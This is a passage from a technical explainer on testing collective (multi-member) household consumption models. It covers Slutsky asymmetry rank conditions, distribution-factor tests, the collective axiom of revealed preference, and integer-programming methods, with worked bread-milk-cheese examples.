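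To check the condition, economists can subtract from the Slutsky matrix its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged), which removes the symmetric part. If the condition holds, the result has rank at most 2(K − 1). Its rank is always even and, with N goods, at most N − 1. It can therefore exceed the limit only if N is at least 2K + 1, which means three goods for a single person, five for a couple and seven for a group of three. With three or four goods, a couple can still violate the full condition, for example by always buying more of whatever becomes more expensive, but asymmetry alone can't show a violation. The asymmetry in the table above is therefore enough to reject a single utility function, but it could not rule out a household with two. This limit matters in practice because economists usually group the thousands of goods households buy into a handful of categories.

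The rank might also show how many people take part in the decisions. As Chiappori and Ekeland (2005), in *Characterizing Group Behavior*, put it, "how you consume is how many you are". Browning and colleagues suggest using the rank to test whether children have a say. If only the parents decide, the deviation from symmetry has a rank of at most one, so a rank of two would point to a third decision maker. The count is only a lower bound, because two members with identical tastes count as one, and so does a couple whose weights never change. This method also assumes that the household decides efficiently. Partners who each choose selfishly, taking the other's purchases as given, can produce a deviation of rank two without a third person.

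### The Canadian budget surveys

Browning and Chiappori tested these conditions on Canadian surveys of household spending, comparing people who lived alone with couples. They divided spending into seven categories, enough that a couple's demand could violate the rank condition. They estimated demand with the quadratic almost ideal demand system, a standard formula in which the fraction of the budget spent on each category depends on the logarithms of prices, the logarithm of real total spending, and the square of that last logarithm.

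Single people passed the symmetry test, but couples failed both that test and a test of income pooling. The couples' deviation from symmetry was consistent with rank one, as the collective model requires, and none of the model's other conditions failed. Kapan, in *Collective Households and “Unitary” Households, and the Role of Outside Options*, found the same pattern for Turkish couples in a 1994 survey. Among couples in which both partners worked, the tests rejected the unitary model but not the collective model.

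The contrast between singles and couples is the most persuasive part of the Canadian study, because the theory predicts it. That couples pass the rank condition is weaker evidence. A test rejects a condition only if the estimates are precise enough to show a violation, and the rank condition is much less restrictive than symmetry.

A further prediction is harder to satisfy by accident. A distribution factor, such as the wife's share of the couple's earnings, affects purchases only through μ, so its effects on the different goods must be proportional to a₁, a₂ and so on. The same numbers appear in the deviation from symmetry, so a couple's response to a change in who earns the money should match the way its price responses differ from a single person's. Chiappori and Ekeland report that this prediction was not rejected in tests on the Canadian spending data and on American data on working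 hours.

### What total purchases cannot reveal

Browning and Chiappori showed that efficient groups must satisfy the rank condition, but not that every demand function satisfying it could come from such a group. Chiappori and Ekeland proved this converse in a 2006 journal article. If a smooth demand function meets the condition near some set of prices, there are K members with well-behaved tastes and price-dependent Pareto weights who would together buy exactly those quantities. The result is local, so it holds only near the starting prices, and they strongly suspected that it would not hold for all prices at once.

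They also showed that the same demand function could come from a group in which every good is private or from one in which every good is shared. An economist who sees only Ana and Ben's total purchases near a given set of prices therefore cannot tell whether they share their heating or their food, or whether they consume what they buy directly or first turn it into something else, such as meals. To learn more, the economist needs additional information, for example that only one member uses a certain good.

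Stronger assumptions about home production can change what the test detects. In a simple version of Gary Becker's model of the family, the household uses everything it buys to make one good, which the members then divide. They may disagree about the division, but they all want as much of the good as possible, so they agree on what to buy. The household's Slutsky matrix is therefore symmetric however many members it has.

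### Two distribution factors, one weight

Many surveys cover a single year in which all households face much the same prices, so economists cannot use them to estimate how demand responds to prices. With no price variation, a single utility function can account for any relation between total spending and purchases. Distribution factors still allow a test, and Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori (2006) set out its general form in *Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors*.

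Suppose that two such factors, the wife's share of the couple's income and the divorce law where they live, vary across couples with the same total spending. If the law changes μ by twice as much as a 10-percentage-point increase in the wife's share does, its effect on every purchase must also be twice as large. The table gives changes in monthly spending, in euros, for two imaginary laws.

| Spending on | Wife's part of income up 10 points | Law A | Ratio | Law B | Ratio |
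|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's clothing | +6 | +12 | 2 | +12 | 2 |
| Children's books | +4 | +8 | 2 | +2 | 0.5 |
| Men's clothing | −3 | −6 | 2 | −6 | 2 |
| Alcohol | −7 | −14 | 2 | −8 | 1.1 |

The responses to law A are consistent with an efficient couple. An economist can also infer from the ratio that moving 20 percentage points of income back to the husband would restore the old balance of power. A change in a single bargaining weight cannot explain the responses to law B. Either the couples are inefficient, or the law affects something besides bargaining power, such as how much parents want to spend on their children.

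Bourguignon and colleagues proved that, without price variation or further assumptions about preferences, equal ratios are necessary and sufficient for the collective model. This holds regardless of which goods are shared, whether the members care about each other, or what they produce at home. The test requires at least two factors, because any response to a single factor fits the model. Bargaining models also predict that if one factor strengthens the wife and another strengthens the husband, the two factors will push each purchase in opposite directions. Bourguignon and colleagues report that earlier Canadian evidence was consistent with this prediction.

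The same condition has another form that is easier to test because an economist can check one good at a time instead of comparing ratios across several equations. If couples with the same total spending and the same spending on women's clothing live under different divorce laws, a difference in income must have offset the effect of the law, so μ is the same for all of them. The law should then make no difference to anything else they buy. But spending on clothing is a choice, so the economist needs an outside source of variation in it, and the available sources are often weak.

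Couples almost always pass these tests, partly because of faulty testing, according to *Is consumption efficiency within households falsifiable?* (Dauphin, Fortin and Lacroix, 2017). Since every factor works through the same bargaining weight, spending on a good must respond to all of the factors or none. Most studies skip this check and test the ratios for all goods together, including goods that appear to respond to only some of the factors. In Bangladeshi data, for example, spending on food responded only to the husband's assets at marriage, and spending on children's clothing only to his schooling, but the joint test of the ratios still did not reject efficiency.

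Of ten studies that Dauphin and colleagues reviewed, four failed the all-or-nothing check and four passed, including Browning and Chiappori's. In the other two, no factor had a statistically significant effect by itself, so the check could not be applied. Even in the Canadian study, each factor affected only two of the seven categories. Dauphin and colleagues then applied both methods to poor rural households in Burkina Faso. Monogamous couples passed the usual ratio test but failed the new one, and households with two wives also failed.

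These results show that the model can fail, but the review probably overstates how often it did. It relied on which published effects were statistically significant, so a study could fail the check only because its estimates were too imprecise to detect a real effect. Dauphin and colleagues call their review informal and acknowledge that a proper joint test would require information missing from the published studies.

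### The assumed formula

The main weakness of these tests is that economists never observe a demand function. They observe a limited number of purchases and choose a formula to fit them, so every test is a joint test of the theory and the formula. If the formula misrepresents how demand responds to income or prices, the estimated matrix may be asymmetric even though the household has one stable utility function. Such formulas are difficult to avoid. Gunsilius and Sithole (2025) note that economists had shown how to test negative semidefiniteness without one, but that the same question for symmetry had remained open. The Canadian results are somewhat reassuring because singles passed under the same approach that couples failed, but a formula that suits people living alone may not suit couples.

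Economists who estimate demand from a survey also treat different households as if they shared one demand function, apart from differences that the economists can measure or represent as random. If wives with high earnings tend to have unusual tastes, the economists may mistake the effect of those tastes for an effect of bargaining power.

In return, the approach allows for error, which an exact revealed-preference test does not. Each estimated response has a margin of error, so a slight asymmetry need not mean that a household fails the test, and economists can use statistical tests to check whether the formula fits. They can also use surveys that record each household only once. When prices never change, no set of purchases can violate GARP, because a household could always prefer the more expensive bundle. Such data can still fail the distribution-factor test, as data from Burkina Faso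 did.

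## The revealed-preference conditions for two or more members

GARP compares a buyer's purchases directly with each other, so it needs no formula for demand. In *The Collective Model of Household Consumption* (2007), Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen derived conditions of the same kind for households with several members. These conditions use only prices and the household's total purchases, so an economist can test them without knowing which goods the members share, how they divide the others, or how they bargain.

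Suppose Ana and Ben buy one unit of bread in week 1, one unit of milk in week 2 and one unit of cheese in week 3, and nothing else. Each week, the good they buy costs c euros and the other two cost 1 euro each.

If c is below 1, the couple always buys the cheapest good and could not have afforded either of the others. Its choices reveal no preferences, so GARP holds. GARP also holds when c is exactly 1, because another choice would not have saved any money. If c is above 1, every pair of weeks violates GARP. For example, the couple bought bread in week 1 although milk was cheaper, and milk in week 2 although bread was cheaper. No single utility function can explain these choices, but two can, provided c is below 2.

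### Dividing the purchases and the prices

Ana and Ben each privately consume part of what the couple buys, and they share the rest. Personalized quantities are one possible division of a purchase into these three parts. The economist sees only the total, so any three non-negative parts that add up to it are admissible.

In Chiappori's model, personalized prices divide the cost of shared goods such as heating. Here they also divide the price of what each member consumes alone. If Ana eats bread and Ben doesn't care, she bears the whole price. If Ben is glad to see her eat, he bears some of it, even though he gets no bread. The 2007 version of the theory does not allow negative personalized prices, so it excludes cases where one member dislikes what the other consumes, such as Ben's smoking.

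Together, the two divisions give each member a record of personalized prices and the personalized quantities chosen at those prices. Ana's share of the couple's spending is the cost of the quantities at her prices, and Ben's share is the cost of the same quantities at his.

Cherchye and colleagues proved that two concave, increasing utility functions rationalize a couple's purchases exactly when there are personalized quantities and prices for which each member's data satisfy GARP.

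A couple that fits the model must meet this condition because, with concave utilities, it maximizes a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The members' weighted marginal utilities from anything they consume therefore add up to its market price, apart from a common factor. Each member's contribution to that sum can serve as their personalized price. At these prices neither member could afford an outcome they like better, so both records satisfy GARP.

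For the converse, Afriat's theorem turns each member's record into a concave utility function, with a marginal utility of income λ for each week. If the ratio of Ana's Pareto weight to Ben's equals Ben's λ divided by Ana's, an extra euro adds the same amount to the weighted sum of their utilities whichever of them receives it. Because the personalized prices add up to the market prices, any alternative with a higher weighted sum must cost more than the couple spent, so their choice is efficient.

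Now let c be 1.5 and suppose all three goods are private, so each member pays the market price for what they eat and nothing for what the other eats. Ana gets 0.8 of the bread, 0.5 of the milk and 0.2 of the cheese, and Ben gets the rest. The table compares what Ana spends each week with what her portions from the other weeks would have cost, in euros.

| Week | Ana's portion | She spends | Her bread would cost | Her milk would cost | Her cheese would cost |
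|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 bread | 1.20 | | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.5 milk | 0.75 | 0.80 | | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.2 cheese | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | |

In week 1 Ana chose bread when she could have afforded either of her other portions, which reveals that she prefers the bread to both. In week 2 she chose milk when she could have afforded the cheese but not the bread, and in week 3 she could have afforded neither of the other portions. She therefore ranks bread first, then milk, then cheese, and her choices satisfy GARP. Ben's portions are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so he ranks the three in the opposite order, and his choices also satisfy GARP.

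Ana's Afriat inequalities hold with utilities of 13, 12 and 0 and marginal utilities of income of 1, 20 and 100. In week 2, for instance, her bread would have cost 5 cents more than her share, so the bread's utility can exceed the milk's by at most 0.05 × 20 = 1. Ben's numbers are the same in reverse order. The ratio of Ana's weight to Ben's therefore falls from 100 in week 1 to 1 in week 2 and 1/100 in week 3.

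These tastes are peculiar because Ana spends all her money on the most expensive good each time. She buys bread when she has 1.20 euros, milk when she has 0.75 and cheese when she has 0.30. But each member is consistent, which is all the theory requires.

The same purchases also fit a couple that shares everything. Both members consume the whole unit each week, and only their prices differ. Let Ana's share of the spending again be 1.20, 0.75 and 0.30 euros. In weeks 1 and 3 she would pay half the price of each good that the couple does not buy. In week 2 she would pay the whole price of bread and none of the price of cheese. She could have afforded milk and cheese in week 1, only cheese in week 2, and neither bread nor milk in week 3, so her ranking is the same as before and Ben's is again the opposite.

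### Why this does not give a direct test

The theorem requires only that some suitable division exists, and the economist doesn't observe the quantities or prices in it. Even with three goods and three weeks, there are 45 numbers to choose, five for each good in each week. Two of the five fix how the couple divides the quantity, and the other three fix Ana's prices for the three parts. One successful division proves that the record fits, but failed attempts can't prove that it doesn't, because there are always infinitely many divisions left to try.

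A computer cannot easily search for unknown prices and quantities that satisfy the conditions. Every GARP comparison multiplies an unknown price by an unknown quantity, so the conditions are not linear in the unknowns. This problem disappears if every good is private and neither member cares what the other consumes, because market prices then apply, or if every good is shared, because both members then consume the observed quantities. For the general model, Cherchye and colleagues looked for conditions that all data consistent with the model must meet and that depend only on the observed prices and bundles.

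### The collective axiom of revealed preference

The economist considers how Ana and Ben might have ranked the observed outcomes, without specifying who consumed what. Ana ranks week 2 by everything about it that matters to her, including what Ben got. The economist doesn't know the rankings but can check whether at least one pair of them is compatible with efficient choices.

A record satisfies the collective axiom of revealed preference, or CARP, if there is a ranking for each member that meets four rules. Here s, t and u stand for observed bundles.

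1. If the couple chose s when it could have afforded t, at least one member likes s at least as well as t.
2. Each member's ranking is transitive, so someone who likes s at least as well as t, and t at least as well as u, likes s at least as well as u.
3. If the couple chose s when it could have afforded t, and one member likes t at least as well as s, then the other likes s at least as well as t. If it could have afforded t and u together, and one member likes t at least as well as s, then the other likes s at least as well as u.
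4. If both members like s at least as well as t, then t cost no more than s would have cost when the couple chose t. If one member likes s at least as well as t and the other likes u at least as well as t, then t cost no more than s and u together would have cost.

In *Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making* (2009), Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen explain every rule except transitivity by the improvement the couple would have missed if the rule failed. If rule 1 failed, both members would have preferred t, which the couple could have bought. If the first part of rule 3 failed, t would have been better for one member and no worse for the other.

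The second part of rule 3 uses the fact that a couple can buy two bundles at once. Suppose Ana likes t at least as well as s, and Ben prefers u to s. If the couple bought t and u together, Ana could have at least what she had with t, and Ben at least what he had with u. Compared with s, Ben would be better off and Ana would be no worse off.

Rule 4 covers cases where the couple would have had money left over. If both members like s at least as well as t, and s was cheaper, they could have bought s and spent the difference on something one of them wanted. The same applies if Ana's preferred bundle and Ben's preferred bundle together cost less than what they bought. For a household with one member, rule 4 is the last rule of GARP, and CARP reduces to GARP.

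The three-good example shows how the rules combine when c is above 1. Under rule 4, Ana and Ben cannot both like bread at least as well as milk, because they paid c euros for the milk in week 2, when bread cost 1 euro. The same rule applied to week 1 means that they cannot both like milk at least as well as bread. But rule 1 requires that at least one of them likes bread at least as well as milk, and that at least one likes milk at least as well as bread.

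If Ana were the person in both cases, she would be indifferent between bread and milk. Rule 3 would then require Ben to like bread at least as well as milk, but rule 4 doesn't allow both of them to. So one member strictly prefers bread and the other strictly prefers milk.

The same reasoning applies to every pair of bundles, so Ana and Ben must rank all three in opposite orders, with the same bundle in the middle. Suppose that bundle is the milk, and Ana prefers the bread to it while Ben prefers the cheese. In week 2 the bread and the cheese together would have cost 2 euros. If c is above 2, the couple could have bought both, made each member at least as well off, and kept some money. This violates rule 4. The argument is the same whichever bundle is in the middle, so no efficient couple with stable tastes could have made these purchases.

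At exactly 2 euros, no money would be left over, but the record still fails. Ben likes the cheese at least as well as the milk, so rule 3 requires Ana to like the milk at least as well as the bread, but she strictly prefers the bread. For c between 1 and 2, opposite rankings violate no rule, which agrees with the division found above for c = 1.5.

A rejection is also possible without the artificial assumption that the couple buys only one good a week. In *The collective model of household consumption* (2005), a draft of the 2007 article, Cherchye and colleagues give an example in which the couple buys all three goods every week.

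| | Quantities of the three goods | Prices of the three goods |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 8, 2, 1 | 5, 2, 1 |
| Week 2 | 2, 1, 8 | 2, 1, 5 |
| Week 3 | 1, 8, 2 | 1, 5, 2 |

In the week the couple bought each bundle, it cost 45 euros, and the other two bundles together would have cost 43. The quantities still have to vary a great deal. The couple bought eight times as much of the first good in week 1 as in week 3, although its price was five times as high in week 1.

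### How much data a rejection needs

Rejecting the two-member collective model takes at least three goods and three observations. Any two weeks of observations are consistent with the model, because Ana could have decided everything in one week and Ben in the other. Any data set with two goods is also consistent with it, because Ana might consume all of the first good and Ben all of the second. Each then prefers more of their own good to less, and a person who consumes only one good never violates GARP.

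Asymmetric price responses can rule out the two-member collective model only when there are at least five goods, but Cherchye and colleagues note that three goods are enough to test the direction of those responses.

These minimums assume the economist sees only the couple's total purchases. They fall if a survey also records assignable quantities, the amounts a particular member consumes. If a diary showed that Ana ate all the bread in week 1 and drank all the milk in week 2, her own choices would violate GARP after two weeks for any c above 1. This result assumes Ben does not care what she eats, because otherwise her consumption would also depend on his tastes.

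A partial record of who consumed what can be enough to test a collective model. In *The revealed preference approach to collective consumption behavior* (2007), Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen construct an example in which the economist knows who consumed some of a couple's goods. The couple's total purchases over two weeks satisfy GARP, because the first bundle cost 28 euros and the second would have cost 30 at the same prices.

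At the first week's prices, the wife's known consumption cost 12 euros, while her part of the second week's bundle would have cost at most 11. At the second week's prices, her known consumption cost 9 euros, while her part of the first week's bundle would have cost at most 8. Her choices are therefore inconsistent, however the couple divided everything else. So a household can pass the test for a single buyer and still fail the test for two members. Without assignable quantities, a household that passes the first test always passes the second, because one member could be the single buyer and the other could consume nothing.

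### Two people who take turns deciding

A record that violates CARP cannot come from an efficient couple. To show that a record fits the model, economists can look for a simple arrangement that would explain it. One such arrangement is a situation-dependent dictatorship, in which one member decides everything at each observation, but not always the same member. The economist tries to sort the observations into two groups that each satisfy GARP. If such a split exists, the record fits the model, with Ana as the dictator in one group and Ben in the other.

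This is enough for the collective model because the dictator consumes the whole bundle and the other member gets nothing. Ana's record then consists of her own choices, which are consistent, and weeks in which she consumes nothing. Those weeks cannot contradict the others because, with no money, she could not have afforded any of the bundles she chose.

In the *Supplement to “The Collective Model of Household Consumption”* (2007), Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen show that a household can have a dictator even though the collective model, by definition, requires each member to have a positive Pareto weight. If Ana is the dictator, Ben's weight can be positive but so small that giving him even his first crumb of bread would add less to the weighted sum of utilities than taking it from Ana would subtract.

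The three-good example with c = 1.5 fails this condition. With three weeks and two possible dictators, one of them must have decided in at least two weeks, and any two weeks violate GARP. But the division into 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 showed that the record fits the model, so failing the dictatorship condition doesn't show that a couple was inefficient. If the couple was efficient, its members must have divided some of the purchases in a less extreme way.

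Cherchye and colleagues extended the condition to less extreme divisions. One member gets a fraction a of the bundle at each observation and the other gets 1 − a, and the two may swap fractions between observations. This is the dictatorship condition when a is zero, and GARP for the household as a whole when a is one half, because the division then never changes. If the condition holds for any value in between, the data also fit the collective model.

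When c is above 1, no value of a works in the example. There are three weeks but only two possible divisions, so at least two weeks must have the same division. A member who receives the same positive fraction of the bundle in both weeks then makes the couple's inconsistent choices on a smaller scale. Dividing each bundle in proportion can therefore explain the record only if Ana's fraction differs in all three weeks, as it does in the division above.

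Records that satisfy CARP but fail the dictatorship condition therefore need further analysis. The exception reported by Cherchye and colleagues is a record of at most four observations, with two members and no assignable quantities. Any such record that satisfies CARP fits the model, even with concave utilities. For long records, they expect the results of the two conditions to be nearly the same. The more bundles one member likes at least as well as the chosen one, the more likely one of them was very cheap. The cost of two preferred bundles together is then close to the cost of one, and rule 4 approaches the requirement for a single decision maker. The argument is informal, and how fast the results converge depends on how much prices and purchases vary.

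### The Collective Afriat Theorem

CARP alone is not always enough for concave utilities. In 2010, Cherchye and colleagues published the Collective Afriat Theorem, which covers the case where the members' utilities need not be concave and each member may dislike what the other consumes.

One assumption remains, local collective non-satiation. Under this assumption, if Ana likes one outcome and Ben likes another, the couple can buy a bundle very close to the two bundles combined and divide it so that neither is worse off than in their own preferred outcome and at least one is better off. If they like the same outcome, a bundle very close to that one is enough. Without such an assumption, any record of purchases would fit the model, as it would for a single buyer. The assumption is harder to satisfy when one member's consumption bothers the other. If Ana's preferred bundle has no cigarettes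 and Ben's has many, buying both may leave her worse off than her own bundle would.

For a finite record, the theorem makes four statements equivalent:

1. Some pair of utility functions with local collective non-satiation rationalizes the record.
2. The record satisfies CARP.
3. There are numbers Aₜ and Bₜ for each observation t such that, for all observations r, s and t, some positive weights α and β give αAᵣ + βBₛ ≤ αAₜ + βBₜ + pₜ·(xᵣ + xₛ − xₜ). If r and s are the same observation, its bundle counts only once.
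4. Some pair of continuous, increasing utility functions with local collective non-satiation rationalizes the record.

In the third statement, Aₜ and Bₜ are Ana's and Ben's utilities at observation t. The inequality compares what the couple did with an alternative in which they buy r for Ana and s for Ben. The weights may differ from one alternative to another. If the utilities are concave, one pair of weights per observation is enough, because the Pareto frontier bulges outward. Otherwise the frontier can have dents, and an outcome inside a dent can be efficient even though it doesn't maximize any weighted sum of the two utilities.

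The fourth statement, unlike its counterpart in Afriat's theorem, does not require concavity. A finite record of purchases at fixed prices cannot show that a single buyer's utility is not concave, but it can show this for a couple. Cherchye and colleagues constructed a record of seven goods over seven weeks that satisfies CARP but fits no pair of concave, increasing utilities.

In week i the couple buys three units of good i and one unit of each other good. Good i costs 11 euros in weeks 1 and 7 and slightly less than 10 euros in weeks 2 to 6, and every other good costs 1 euro. At each week's prices, that week's bundle costs more than any other single bundle, so Ana and Ben must again rank the bundles in opposite orders. In weeks 1 and 7 the week's bundle costs 39 euros and any two others together cost 38, so these two bundles must be at the ends of the rankings. In the other weeks the week's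 bundle costs slightly less than any two others together, which CARP allows. Suppose Ana prefers the earlier bundles and Ben prefers the later ones.

For Ana to pass GARP at week 4's personalized prices, her share of that week's spending must not exceed what the bundle from week 1, 2 or 3 would have cost her. Likewise, Ben's share must not exceed what the bundle from week 5, 6 or 7 would have cost him. Together their shares almost equal the full cost of one earlier bundle plus one later bundle. So Ana must bear almost the whole price of everything in the earlier bundles, and Ben almost the whole price of everything in the later ones.

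But a personalized price belongs to a part of the purchase, such as "good 1 that Ana consumes privately", not to the week. Ana and Ben cannot both bear almost the whole price of the same part, so the largest part of good 1 in week 3 must be of a different kind from the largest part in week 5.

The same argument applies to any two weeks with another week between them. Weeks 1, 3, 5 and 7 would therefore need four different kinds of consumption, but there are only three (private to Ana, private to Ben and shared), so no suitable division exists. The same reasoning covers every other order that CARP allows. The problem does not arise when utilities are not concave, because the value of a little more of a good then puts a weaker limit on the value of a very different bundle.

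### What the theorem hides about sharing

CARP is also the necessary and sufficient condition for two narrower models. In one, all goods are private and members care only about their own consumption. In the other, all goods are shared. Purchases that fit the general model fit both of these, so one cannot tell from total purchases whether a couple shares its food or divides it. Chiappori and Ekeland had found the same for smooth demand functions near a given set of prices, and it holds for all prices when utilities are not required to be concave. Requiring concavity gives the two models different conditions, so purchase data can sometimes distinguish them.

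Even without concavity, the models can be told apart if we assume that both members always want more of every good. Cherchye and colleagues give a four-week record that, under this assumption, fits a couple with private goods but not one that shares everything.

| | Bread, milk, cheese bought | Prices of bread, milk, cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 5, 2, 2 |
| Week 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 2, 2, 9 |
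| Week 3 | 1, 2, 0 | 2, 5, 2 |
| Week 4 | 1, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |

The choices in the first three weeks imply that the members rank those bundles in opposite orders, with the cheese of week 2 in the middle. Suppose Ana prefers week 1 and Ben prefers week 3. In week 4 the couple could have bought the cheese for half of what it spent, so at least one of them likes the week 4 bundle at least as well as the cheese. If it is Ana, she likes the week 4 bundle better than the week 3 bundle, even though the week 3 bundle has the same amount of bread and more milk. If it is Ben, he likes the week 4 bundle better than the week 1 bundle, even though the week 1 bundle has the same amount of milk and more bread.

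This is easy to explain with private goods, because one member can get less even when the couple buys more. If the couple shares everything, both members consume the larger bundle, so at least one of them would have been happier with less bread or milk. CARP allows such preferences, but the assumption that more is always better rules them out.

### Groups of any size

For a group of M members, the economist divides each purchase into M private parts and one shared part. Each member has a personalized price for every part, and the members' prices for each part add up to the market price. The observed purchases are consistent with M concave, increasing utility functions exactly when some such division of quantities and prices makes every member's personal record satisfy GARP. With one member, this condition is ordinary GARP.

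CARP also extends to groups of more than two members. If the group could have afforded another bundle, and all members but one like that bundle at least as much as the chosen one, then the remaining member must like the chosen bundle at least as much as the other. If every member likes some bundle at least as much as the chosen one, then the chosen bundle must not cost more than those bundles combined, counting each bundle once. For a group of M members, the dictatorship condition divides the observations into M sets instead of two.

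A record can rule out a household of M members only if it has at least M + 1 goods and M + 1 observations. With fewer goods, a different member could consume each good, and with fewer observations, a different member could decide each week. Three members can therefore explain the record in the three-good example, however high c is.

The 2007 supplement also shows how a longer record can rule out a larger group. Suppose a group of M members bought M + 1 bundles, and each bundle cost more than all the others together would have cost at the same prices. Each member has a favourite, so at least one bundle is nobody's favourite. In the week when the group bought that bundle, it could have bought all the others for less and given every member at least what they had with their favourite. The choice was therefore inefficient.

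If the three-good example is extended to M + 1 goods and weeks, the other M bundles together cost M euros, so any price c above M euros rules out M members. The price must therefore exceed 3 euros to rule out three members and 10 to rule out ten. The requirements are even more extreme when the group buys some of every good. Cherchye and colleagues give a six-good example that rules out five members. Each week the group buys ten units of one good at 14 euros each and one unit of each of the others at 1 euro. This costs 145 euros, and the five other bundles together would have cost 140.

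With one buyer and two goods, it is enough to compare bundles in pairs, but this shortcut also fails for larger groups. *Transitive preferences in multi-member households* (Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues, 2014) shows that in the general model for several members, transitivity matters whenever there are more goods than members. Data with no more goods than members always fit the model, so any test that can reject it has to check chains of comparisons.

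## Computing the test and bounding each member's share

A computer can check GARP almost instantly for a single buyer, even with hundreds of observations. Testing a couple is harder because the test must consider which member preferred the chosen bundle in each comparison. If Ana and Ben bought bundle s when they could have afforded bundle t, then Ana prefers s, or Ben does, or both do. A record of T observations has T² − T ordered pairs of bundles, so with three possibilities for each pair there can be up to 3 to the power (T² − T) combinations, or about 5 × 10²⁶ for eight observations.

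### How hard the problem is

Talla Nobibon, Cherchye and colleagues (2015) proved in *Revealed preference tests of collectively rational consumption behavior* that the test is NP-complete when all goods are private. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, here a division of every purchase between Ana and Ben. But nobody knows a method that always finds a solution quickly, and such a method would also quickly solve many other problems that most computer scientists consider hard. Earlier work had shown that the tests for CARP and for a situation-dependent dictatorship are also NP-complete.

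Much of the difficulty comes from chains of comparisons. Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues showed in *The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference for Collective Households* that a version of CARP without transitivity is easy to test for two members, because each conclusion about one member forces a conclusion about the other. Take the earlier record in which the couple buys bread, then milk, then cheese, each at more than twice the price of the other two goods. Suppose Ana prefers the bread to the milk. Because the couple could always have bought the other two goods together, Ben must then prefer the milk to the cheese, Ana the cheese to the bread, and Ben the bread to the milk. But they can't both prefer the bread to the milk, because they bought the milk when bread was cheaper. Supposing instead that Ben prefers the bread to the milk leads to the same contradiction.

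A record that fails this simpler test also fails CARP, except in borderline cases where costs are exactly equal, but a record that passes may still fail CARP. The simpler test doesn't help if all goods are private, because the economist must then also find each member's quantities. Smeulders and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete even without transitivity.

### Two ways to shrink the problem

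In their 2009 study of Russian couples, Cherchye and colleagues used two methods to reduce the number of combinations. The first drops every observation that isn't involved in a GARP violation. Ana and Ben can both agree with everything the couple's choices imply about such a week, so that week can't create a conflict between them. If the whole record satisfies GARP, no observations remain to be tested.

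The second device splits the remaining observations into independent subsets. Two weeks need to be in the same subset only if chains of revealed comparisons lead from each to the other. If all the chains between two groups of weeks run in one direction, both members can again agree with them, so the computer can test each group separately.

Suppose an eight-week record has violations only among weeks 1 to 3 and among weeks 5 to 7. Each group has six ordered pairs and at most 3⁶ = 729 combinations, so the computer checks at most 1,458 in total. Separating the weeks removes few combinations if one long cycle connects them all. Both devices also assume that the economist sees only total purchases, because with assignable quantities a couple can satisfy GARP and still fail the collective test.

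### The program for private goods

Mixed-integer programming solves problems with linear constraints in which some unknowns can take any value and others must be whole numbers. For private goods, the unknowns are each member's quantities xᵐₜ and share of spending ρᵐₜ in week t, and a variable zᵐₛₜ for each member and each ordered pair of weeks. Here m stands for Ana (A) or Ben (B). The variable zᵐₛₜ must be 0 or 1, and 1 means the member's portion in week s is revealed preferred to their portion in week t.

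The economist knows the prices pₜ, the couple's purchases xₜ and its spending yₜ. Some assignable quantities kᵐₜ may also be known, such as a person's own leisure or clothing that only one partner could wear. Where nothing is known, kᵐₜ is zero. The record fits the model if some values of the unknowns satisfy six constraints for both members and all weeks:

1. xᴬₜ + xᴮₜ = xₜ
2. xᵐₜ ≥ kᵐₜ
3. ρᵐₜ = pₜ·xᵐₜ
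4. ρᵐₛ − pₛ·xᵐₜ < Mₛ zᵐₛₜ
5. zᵐₛᵤ + zᵐᵤₜ ≤ 1 + zᵐₛₜ
6. ρᵐₜ − pₜ·xᵐₛ ≤ yₜ(1 − zᵐₛₜ)

The first two constraints require the portions to add up to the purchase and each member's portion to include everything that member is known to have consumed. The third calculates each member's share.

The other three impose GARP. The left side of constraint 4 is the money a member would have had left in week s after buying their week t portion instead. If this amount is zero or positive, the inequality fails when z is 0, so z must be 1. Mₛ is any number larger than the couple's spending in week s, so the inequality always holds when z is 1. Constraint 5 makes the preferences transitive, because if both variables on the left are 1, the one on the right must be 1 too.

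Constraint 6 is the last rule of GARP. If z is 1, the right side is zero, so the member's week t portion must cost no more than their week s portion would have cost at week t prices. If z is 0, the constraint has no effect, because no member's share exceeds the couple's total spending.

Once the solver has fixed the z variables, the remaining problem is an ordinary linear program. The solver doesn't need to try every combination of z values, because it fixes a few variables at a time and, if the constraints already conflict, discards every combination that includes those values.

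This program, which Cherchye and colleagues developed, becomes very large for long records. With 100 observations, it has 19,800 binary variables and almost two million transitivity constraints. Talla Nobibon and colleagues replaced constraint 5 by giving each member a utility number for every week and requiring z to be 1 exactly when the number for week s is at least as high as the number for week t. Since the ordering of numbers is transitive, about 40,000 constraints are enough. In tests on Dutch couples' spending and leisure, this version handled records two to three times as long as the original could, and solved problems with up to 120 observations in ten minutes on a desktop computer.

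For longer records they used simulated annealing, which starts from one division of the purchases, counts the conflicting comparisons and repeatedly changes the division to reduce them, sometimes accepting a worse one to avoid getting stuck. It handled records about twice as long, but it can only return "yes" or "undecided", because a failed search doesn't prove that no solution exists. With no time limit, it found a solution for the full Dutch sample of more than 500 observations. That sample combined many couples, so the test treated them as one couple with fixed tastes. A single household seldom provides a record that long, except perhaps in supermarket scanner data. The Russian survey provided eight observations per couple, few enough for either version of the program.

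### A record worked by hand

The following record is adapted from an example by Cherchye and colleagues. Each week the couple buys one unit of one good. Prices are in euros.

| | Bought | Price of bread | Price of milk | Price of cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Bread | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| Week 2 | Milk | 10 | 12 | 1 |
| Week 3 | Cheese | 6 | 6 | 10 |

With two members and six ordered pairs of weeks, there are 12 binary variables and 4,096 combinations. The constraints for Ana and Ben rule out nearly all of them.

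In week 1 the couple spent 12 euros, and the milk would have cost 10, so the amounts that Ana and Ben would have had left in constraint 4 add up to 2 euros. These amounts can't both be negative, so at least one member prefers the bread to the milk. Constraint 6 for week 2 rules out both members preferring the bread, because the milk cost more than the bread that week.

The same applies to every pair of weeks, so Ana and Ben must rank the three goods in opposite orders, as in the earlier three-good example. This leaves six possibilities.

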